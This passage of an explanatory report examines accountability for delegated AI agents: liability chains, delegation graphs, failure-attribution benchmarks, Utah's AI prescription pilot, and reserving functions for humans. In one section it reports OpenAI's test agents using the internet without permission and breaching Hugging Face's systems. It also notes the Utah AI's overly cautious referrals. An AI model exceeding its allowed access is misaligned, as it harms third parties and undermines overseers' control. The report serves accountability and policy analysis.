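Shrinking permissions at each delegation does not by itself protect a budget. If the travel agent gave two payment agents permission to spend €760 each, neither permission would exceed the travel agent's own, but together they could spend €1,520. Somebody, perhaps Nora's bank, has to keep a running total.

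They would not necessarily have stopped the wrong booking either. The restriction to 12–15 March stays on the list, but a bank that sees only a payee and an amount cannot check it. Bucci and Lu describe this as a general difficulty in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group. Some of the conditions attached to a delegation are often lost when authority moves between systems, and a system that acts on the incomplete version can exceed what the principal intended. They also point out that a principal may withdraw permission just as an agent is using it. If Nora cancels while the payment is going through, the companies need to have agreed beforehand whether it completes.

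### Signed reports

Nora's assistant has no contract with the payment agent, and the travel agent may not want to reveal which supplier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues therefore make each agent responsible for checking the one it hired. The travel agent checks the payment agent's work, writes a short report listing the task completed, a quality score and the resources used, signs it cryptographically and sends it to the assistant. An independent body certifies that the travel agent checks its suppliers properly. At the end of the job, the assistant checks the travel agent's work, then the signed evidence that the travel agent checked the payment agent's work.

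The signature stops the travel agent from later denying or altering its report, but the report can still be wrong. If the travel agent compared only the payee and the amount, it would honestly report success on a room booked for the wrong weekend. Errors also accumulate. If each report in a chain of ten is correct 98 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all ten are correct only about 82 percent of the time.

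Under the proposal, agents would delegate only work whose result somebody can check, and would keep dividing a task until each part can be checked. Checking dates and prices is easier than checking whether a hotel has "some character". Agents could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The payment agent could prove that Nora's total was under €800 without showing anybody her card statement.

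Such proofs can't correct false information that a hotel supplied, and they take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people with less money will end up with unchecked agents, so they want a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks on tasks such as payments.

### Liability that runs back up the chain

Under the proposal, Nora can hold the assistant responsible for the whole job, even if a subcontractor made the mistake, so she does not have to find out who made it. The assistant recovers the loss from the travel agent, which recovers it from the payment agent if the payment agent was at fault. A homeowner has much the same arrangement with a builder who hires an electrician.

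Tomašev and colleagues describe agents holding one another liable, but a program cannot pay damages, so the arrangement works only if each agent's identity can be traced to a company or a person. That defendant may be insolvent, as in any liability case, and the problem may be worse here if tiny firms can offer agents worldwide.

To make the promises credible, each agent would pay a deposit before it starts, and the customer's payment would stay in escrow until somebody approved the work. The customer could challenge the result within a fixed period by putting up a matching deposit. A panel of human experts or AI agents would settle disputes that software could not. If Nora noticed the wrong dates after that period, the travel agent might owe her nothing, though its reputation would suffer.

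The deposits may also be too small. A sample bid in the paper, included to illustrate a data format, offers to do a job for about $5 with a deposit of 50 cents. A deposit of a tenth of the fee would do little to compensate somebody who had lost €420.

Because this liability arises from contracts, it protects only people who have a contract with someone in the chain. If the travel agent crashes a small guesthouse's website by sending too many requests, the owner has no such contract and has to rely on ordinary negligence law.

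### Liability firebreaks

Nora cannot reasonably be expected to audit a fifth subcontractor she has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", which are points fixed in advance by contract. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human for new authority.

Suppose the only room within Nora's budget is non-refundable and comes from an unknown reseller's agent. The travel agent must either guarantee the booking or ask her. If one such booking in 50 goes wrong and the room costs €420, the guarantee costs the travel agent an average of €8.40 per booking, so a company that earns €10 on the trip will probably ask her.

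A firebreak keeps somebody answerable at every point, but the agent's owner has a reason to ask the human for approval when the risk is high, and her answer can move that risk back to her. Nora might press "yes" on her phone late at night, with much less information about the reseller than the travel agent has, and so give the company a defence. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn about moral crumple zones and alarm fatigue in delegation chains. A fair request would state what could go wrong, how much Nora could lose and who would pay.

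The paper says that irreversible actions need stricter firebreaks but does not work out where to put them. It proposes a design and contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence on how often agents would stop, what guarantees would cost or whether users would read the requests.

### The delegation graph

Nora's four permissions form a small tree. The tree becomes part of a network once the payment agent works for thousands of customers and the travel agent uses several suppliers. A delegation graph is a formal record of that network. Each person, company and agent is a point, and each grant of authority is an arrow labelled with the task, the limits, an expiry date and the signature of whoever granted it.

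Let P(e) be the set of actions that arrow e permits. An agent's action a is authorised only if a path of valid arrows e₁, …, eₙ leads from a principal to that agent and

a ∈ P(e₁) ∩ … ∩ P(eₙ).

Every grant along the path must allow the action. For money, the record must also show that an agent and everyone it hired have together spent no more than the limit it received. An auditor applying the first rule to Nora's hotel would find the payment unauthorised, because her own grant covers only 12–15 March. The bank could not have seen this, but anyone with both the graph and the booking can.

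The graph should also record who can stop each agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate (its revocable authority to act for somebody) from its ownership, which includes the power to shut it down. Different parties can control the two. Nora can withdraw the travel agent's authority to act for her, but only the company that runs it can switch it off.

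Bucci and Lu want to make it a design requirement that a chain of authority can be reconstructed, because otherwise each organisation keeps its own records in its own way. However, a complete graph of the chain would reveal a lot, including Nora's movements and the travel agent's suppliers. Companies could each keep their own part and release it only in a dispute, but if one part were missing, the chain could not be fully traced.

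### What current standards record

Tomašev and colleagues compared their scheme with four protocols that agents already use. A protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages that lets programs from different companies work together.

| Protocol | What it could do for Nora's trip | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connect an agent to a calendar or booking tool | Fine limits on how an agent uses a tool; any treatment of liability |
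| A2A (Agent2Agent) | Let the assistant find the travel agent and follow its progress | A standard place to attach proof that work was done properly |
| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | Carry signed permission to spend | Payment held until delivery; a way to take money back |
| UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol) | Standardise the search, the choice and the checkout | Support for tasks that are not purchases |

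AP2 comes closest to recording what the user agreed to. Its central document is the mandate, a cryptographically signed statement that lets an agent spend money for somebody. In the version Google launched in September 2025, a user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while a user who will be away signs an instruction in advance, with limits such as Nora's €800. Sellers and banks can check the signature, and the limit caps what she can lose. But a mandate proves only what Nora authorised, and it does not get her a refund if the agent chooses badly within its terms.

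Governments have begun to work on the same gaps. In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, make specific people accountable for it, and require human approval before important steps, such as an irreversible payment. Organisations should also test and monitor agents and tell users what the agents can do. Under this framework, the company behind Nora's assistant should decide in advance which bookings need her approval. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty for that alone.

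In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-written standards, openly developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how existing identity standards could show which agent is acting and on whose authority. Common standards would help most where agents from different companies interact, because one firm can currently make little use of another's logs, but they would not settle who pays for harm.

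### Is Nora bound by what the agent bought?

If Nora sent a human assistant to book the hotel, she would be bound by any booking she had authorised. She might also be bound by a booking that exceeded her instructions if she had led the hotel to believe the assistant had authority to make it. Software cannot be an agent in this legal sense. Courts and statutes tend to treat what it does as the act of the person who uses it.

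In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two programs form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. The Act also lets a person undo the effect of some mistakes they make while dealing with a seller's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct the error. That rule helps someone who types 11 rooms instead of 1, but it is much less clear that it helps when the buyer's own program makes the mistake.

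A case from Singapore shows how a court may deal with an obvious error in trades between computer programs. In 2017 a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange called Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, the trader who had profited, sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the trades stood. No human had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, and found that the programmer had not set out to exploit someone else's mistake.

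That test worked because the software followed fixed rules that one person wrote. It works poorly for an assistant built on a large language model, whose developers never considered Nora's hotel.

Nora will therefore probably have to pay the hotel and then claim against the company behind the assistant. She cannot use the EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases, because it does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates. A signed mandate could improve her position. If she had set an €800 limit only in her message to the assistant and it booked a €950 trip, the seller could not have known about the limit. She would have a good argument that the seller should have refused the booking if it had received a mandate stating that limit.

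### Finding the agent and the step that failed

If liability runs back up the chain, Nora can be compensated before anyone finds the cause, but the three companies still have to settle who bears the loss. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the cause. They usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistaken step that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success.

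*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two measures of how well a method traces a failure to its source. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the method picks the exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may act many times in a single task.

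Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs. According to *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026), one early method found the step that caused the failure in only 12.28 percent of the runs from hand-built systems. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested on this collection was markedly worse at identifying that step than at identifying the agent responsible.

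Results have since improved a lot. In October 2026, Deng, Zheng and colleagues reported in *DeFA* that their method reached 72.3 percent agent accuracy and 52.7 percent step accuracy on Who&When. The method first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and has a language model choose the decisive error.

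In one run, a team of agents had to count how many films appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12. Another overlooked a film when it compared the lists at step 16, so the team counted five films instead of six at step 19. The new method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. When the same language model read each whole log and named a step, it was right only 17.9 percent of the time. With that model, the best rival method reached 43.5 percent, and the new method scored about nine points higher.

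Deng and colleagues did better still on a sample from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, with 85.4 percent agent accuracy and 80.3 percent step accuracy. The newer collection seems to be easier. With the same language model, the method that simply reads the log scored 17.9 percent on the older collection and 69.7 percent on the newer one. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping the 12,326 that then failed.

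This gives each run a known cause of failure, whereas people labelled the original Who&When by reading logs, without rerunning the tasks to check their labels. But a single inserted error may stand out more than a natural one, and real failures often have several causes. So the figure for a dispute like Nora's could be closer to the older results.

Another way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and run the task again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses this way, but notes that a successful correction need not be at the earliest cause. Correcting the travel agent's dates would have prevented Nora's loss, and so would having the payment agent check them. Both steps were decisive in Chockler and Halpern's sense, and a method that must name only one will leave out the other.

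At 72.3 percent agent accuracy, a method would identify the wrong agent in 277 of 1,000 disputes. That is accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but a court should not rely on it to decide who pays. Even a correct result identifies only a program, not the human decisions behind its error. The travel agent may have confused the dates because its owner chose a cheap model or skipped a test, and the log of the run would not show this.

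### Who answered for the July 2026 incident

After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it was clear that the agents were OpenAI's. But Hugging Face had not delegated anything to OpenAI, so it would have had no claim under a rule that passes liability up a chain of contracts.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI and called for "radical transparency", according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. He asked OpenAI for the complete records of what its agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

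Public authorities had more power to make demands. On 4 August, Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all its records of the breach. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company conceded in that account that earlier signals could have prevented the breach.

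Formal demands followed:

- Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the problem, as Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reported.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena for details of the company's model security, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
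- The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.
- Delaware served a subpoena too, a year after it had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, on its most advanced models until it had done further security work. It also promised to monitor its models' written reasoning more widely. These measures may well make a repeat less likely, but OpenAI chose them itself. By early November the investigations had led to many questions for the company but, so far as the public record shows, no penalty.

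Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved helps OpenAI present the breach as something nobody could have foreseen. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission and did not stop the test. After a more serious alert in early July, the company made partial repairs and resumed testing days before the breach.

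That argument is persuasive about blame, since staff had warnings and the power to stop, but it is less useful for prevention. OpenAI's account also examines how training and evaluation encouraged the agents to misbehave, which engineers need to understand even if managers made every important decision. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Investigators can ask why OpenAI fired them, since the timing alone does not show the reason.

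They will depend heavily on evidence that OpenAI holds. Nearly everything the public knows comes from OpenAI's report and conference talk, a post by Hugging Face, and a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. That review did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI had investigated itself.

Constantin reported that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames, which OpenAI used only internally. If so, a company can have more legal duties for an agent that books hotels for customers than for a more capable agent that it never sells.

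## Which functions should stay with people, and how can a function be taken back?

Records and contracts can settle who answers for an agent's mistake, but only after somebody has decided to give the agent the task. Some tasks may belong with people no matter how well a machine performs them. An organisation that hands over a task may want it back after its staff have forgotten how to do it.

### Reasons to keep a function with people

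Suppose a city wants software to decide when to take a child from their parents. The parents could object that somebody must be accountable for the decision. For a wrong air fare, it may be enough for the company to pay compensation, as Air Canada had to. Parents who lose a child will also want to know why, and a social worker who only passed on the software's result cannot tell them. If accountability includes giving reasons, a person must have weighed those reasons before the decision took effect.

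The parents could also say that the city owes them human judgement. A social worker can listen to things the forms don't cover, and can decide to be merciful. Susienka's argument about dignity applies here even if the software would have reached the same conclusion. But an official with 90 seconds per file can exercise little judgement, and some parents would prefer consistent software to a prejudiced official. If a city reserves the decision for people, it therefore has to give them enough time to make it.

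A wrong decision may also be impossible to undo. The city can pay a missed benefit late, but a child wrongly taken from their family for two years can't get that time back. By itself, irreversible harm is a better reason to require strong evidence before the handoff, and a second opinion before each removal, than to insist on a human decider. If social workers wrongly removed 5 children in every 1,000 cases and software wrongly removed 3, insisting on social workers would mean two more wrongful removals per 1,000 cases. The case for people is stronger when nobody knows the software's error rate, or when one faulty update could affect hundreds of families before anybody noticed.

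### The case for handing over more decisions

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The author, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It is a personal guest post and does not represent Forethought's position.

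The essay's main argument is that AIs could make much better decisions than people. Developers can try to build virtues into AIs, whereas human evolution was not directed at making people good. AIs may also become far more intelligent than people, and some future decisions may come too fast for a human to make. Past societies committed terrible moral errors, such as systematic discrimination and needless wars, and it would be suspicious if the present one were the first to avoid them. The author therefore wants AIs that reflect on ethics and change their minds, because an AI permanently fixed to today's values would also keep their mistakes.

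Bentham's Bulldog would hand most critical decisions to AIs only after strong evidence that they are not scheming. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and be intelligent enough for the decisions. They should first prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise on high-stakes decisions for a time.

One objection is that this would disenfranchise people. The author replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that taking part in democracy may matter mainly because it leads to good decisions. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

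The comparison with representatives leaves out that voters can remove them at the next election. An AI's willingness to revise its own values does not give anyone else the power to overrule it. The author's evidence about today's models is also thin, because reasonable answers to questions about high-stakes decisions do not show how a model would use power.

Simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could have jailed far fewer people than judges did. If even part of that gain is real, a state that reserves bail decisions for unaided judges jails people unnecessarily. Anyone who wants to reserve a function for people should take that harm into account.

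### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Writers on AI safety distinguish two kinds of handoff. People hand over trust when an AI system could seriously harm them and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the system chooses what happens, or when a person formally chooses but accepts whatever the system recommends.

A hospital can hand over decisions and trust separately. If an AI agent writes the software for the hospital's drug pumps and nobody can fully check the code, the hospital has handed over trust, even though doctors still choose every dose. If a program sets appointment times that a receptionist can easily change, the hospital has handed over decisions but little trust.

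Each kind needs different safeguards. The hospital can rely less on trusting the pump software if it limits the software's access, monitors it and can stop it. These measures do little about a scheduling program that faithfully follows its instructions but prioritises short queues over long consultations. A charity's board faces the same problem when it hires a chief executive who would never deceive it but wants to take the charity in another direction.

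In practice, it is hard to say exactly when trust has been handed over. All of a company's employees could ruin it if they acted together, yet few people would say that its shareholders have handed over trust. Employees have different interests and can report one another, whereas a thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw. It may therefore be more useful to ask how many independent checks remain than to look for that moment, and a hurried reviewer's signature hardly counts as a check.

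### Functions that contractors may not perform

American law has long reserved some work for public employees. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. These functions include using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgements on the government's behalf. A 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office lists prosecuting crimes, commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and setting agency policy as examples.

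The policy letter lets contractors use discretion if existing policy limits the range of acceptable decisions and officials approve or regularly oversee the results. Contractors may also advise, but their work must not be so extensive or so close to a final decision that it pre-empts the official's judgement.

These rules cover contractors, so they do not directly settle what an agency may do with its own software, but the test still works quite well for machines. An official who signs one of a vendor's ready-made refusals every few seconds has let the vendor pre-empt the decision. The vendor of a language model may also have influenced how the system treats doubtful evidence, and an update could change that treatment without any official choosing to change it.

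However, the test would not have stopped Robodebt. Whoever averaged the incomes had no discretion. Public officials made the value judgements when they chose that method and made recipients disprove the debt. Reserving a function for government employees ensures that someone can answer for the decision, but not that the decision is good.

The policy letter also requires an agency to keep enough skilled employees to stay in control of its mission, even when contractors may do the work. This requirement is less well known but may be more useful here. An agency that replaces its last experienced caseworkers with software could follow every rule about final approval and still be unable to tell whether the software is wrong.

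### Human control over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the duration and the kind of target. If the weapon cannot finish within those limits, it must stop or request an operator's input.

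Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. A missile travelling at 900 metres per second arrives about 22 seconds after it is detected 20 kilometres away. If an officer had to approve every interception, the delay could kill the people the rule was meant to protect. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

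The word "appropriate" allows for such differences but gives a court or outside inspector little to measure. The directive is also departmental policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. A treaty would be harder to change, and many countries want one. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in October for a United Nations resolution on the subject. Seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, while the committee chair proposed 2028.

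The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, had to make the decision. On 21 November they agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both the United States and Russia. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) says experts have two years to draft the text.

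The talks failed to produce a mandate for a binding treaty, but governments agreed to start writing rules after 13 years of discussion. Some coverage called this outcome a collapse and some called it an advance. Any of the 128 parties can still block the result, because it requires consensus. So far, the process has not reserved any targeting decision for a person.

### Why people lose the ability to take over

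An organisation may reserve the right to take a function back but be unable to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why, mostly in the context of industrial plants. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens.

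Both parts of that job are difficult. Even a motivated person's attention slips after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date picture of the process, and automation deprives the operator of both. Since the machine tends to hand back control when conditions are abnormal, the operator may need more skill than before automation. Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants relied on people who had learned by running them manually, which their successors would never have done.

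The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator.

Later research on pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. A test that only checks whether someone can still operate the controls could miss the decline in these other skills. Drivers who take back control of a car face a similar problem within seconds, but people in an office may not notice it for years.

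#### The Polish colonoscopy study

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at whether doctors became less skilled at colonoscopy after they started using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres started using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

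The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

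The study was observational, so it cannot prove that AI made the doctors worse. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and the patients, the workload or other things may have changed between the two periods. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, or whether doctors would recover after some practice without AI.

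One plausible mechanism is that doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's highlights search less thoroughly without them. In a 2022 experiment, Joel Troya and colleagues tracked endoscopists' eyes and found that their gaze travelled less across the screen when they had AI support. A stronger test would randomly give AI to some doctors and not others, then measure how both groups perform without it, ideally on the same recordings so that differences between patients could not explain the result.

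### How to keep a function recoverable

Organisations can take precautions without waiting for that trial, because precautions are easier than rebuilding a lost skill. The simplest is for staff to keep doing some of the work themselves. A clinic could schedule regular examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate. A benefits office could have officers decide a random sample of cases before they see the software's answer, which would maintain their skills and test the software.

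An office also needs enough staff to take a function back. If software decides 10,000 cases a month and one officer can decide 200, a complete return to manual work would need 50 officers. An office that has kept five can handle only 1,000 cases a month. It should decide in advance which cases come first, perhaps those of people with no other income, and where it could borrow more staff. It could test this plan by turning the software off for a day. Knight Capital's staff had to improvise while the market was open, and their attempted repair made things worse.

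If a system's use has an expiry date, the function returns to people unless somebody shows that the system should continue, so nobody has to persuade the organisation to stop using something everyone is used to. An expiry date is only useful if the organisation keeps staff who can do the work. Otherwise it will have to renew the system even if the evidence is against it.

A person who resumes a task also needs to know its current state. System logs are precise but leave out intentions and conversations, while a departing worker can explain those but forgets things. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover*, tested a way to combine logs with workers' accounts. Participants did part of a task under time pressure and with interruptions, then wrote a handover report. The researchers' software compared each report with the logs, removed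 outdated facts, marked conflicts and recorded the source of each fact.

Across 13 cases, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. They also contained much less misinformation than summaries a language model wrote from the same material. The researchers estimated usefulness from how much searching a report would save, but did not have anybody resume the task. The participants' own reports contained advice on strategy that the measure did not count. An organisation that takes work back from an AI agent may have no human report to combine with the logs, which is another reason to keep somebody involved throughout.

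### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged handoff of prescription renewals to AI. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic, an AI system from a company of the same name, to renew a prescription. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI.

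The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI checks a national prescription database, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug is working. If it finds no problem, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor.

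The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
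| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10 percent of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. The patient numbers are also small for detecting rare dangerous mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in 1.2 percent of cases, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 250 patients without one. If ten dangerous renewals occurred in a month during the last phase, a 5 percent sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 percent sample about 65 percent.

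#### Who answers for a bad renewal

The state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This keeps the doctor out of a moral crumple zone, but patients can learn little about who made the decision from the name on the prescription. Patients keep their right to sue the company, which must also cover claims against the state agencies.

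Doctronic advertises on its web page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, that the programme carries malpractice insurance. The agreement requires adequate financial resources but not insurance, so the state should make insurance a condition. Doctronic also tells patients on that page that a doctor need not approve each renewal, although phase one requires a doctor's approval every time.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its head said he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still approving every renewal (Utah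 Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). They invited the board to examine the data, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

#### Results so far

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommendations, but this figure makes the AI look better by counting disagreements between doctors as successes. The AI sent the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and the reviewers considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious.

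Doctronic's own doctors supplied these figures, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the state removed one drug from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, mentions neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefit. An outside team had found weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

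#### Could Utah take the function back?

Returning prescription renewals to doctors is easy on paper, because the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctors elsewhere in Utah still renew prescriptions, so patients could go to them. That could change if the pilot succeeds. Doctronic's co-founder hopes AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients, and a doctor with that many could not suddenly resume all their renewals. The company can also end the agreement at any time, so the state needs a plan for that too.

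A doctor who takes over from the AI will need the patient's history. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point but exempts its AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The slides list better access to health records and continuity of care among the pilot's improvements, which would help fill this gap.

The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after launch. Its 12-month term began at signing in October 2025, more than two months before the first patient took part. Any renewals under the agreement after late October 2026 depend on the one extension it allows, which can last up to a year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's newer contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), sensibly starts the 12 months when customers can first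 use the product.

In October, Utah expanded the programme with pilots for first acne prescriptions, more prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These pilots could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal can usually rely on one an earlier doctor made, so Doctronic's agreement rates are weak evidence of whether the new systems are ready.
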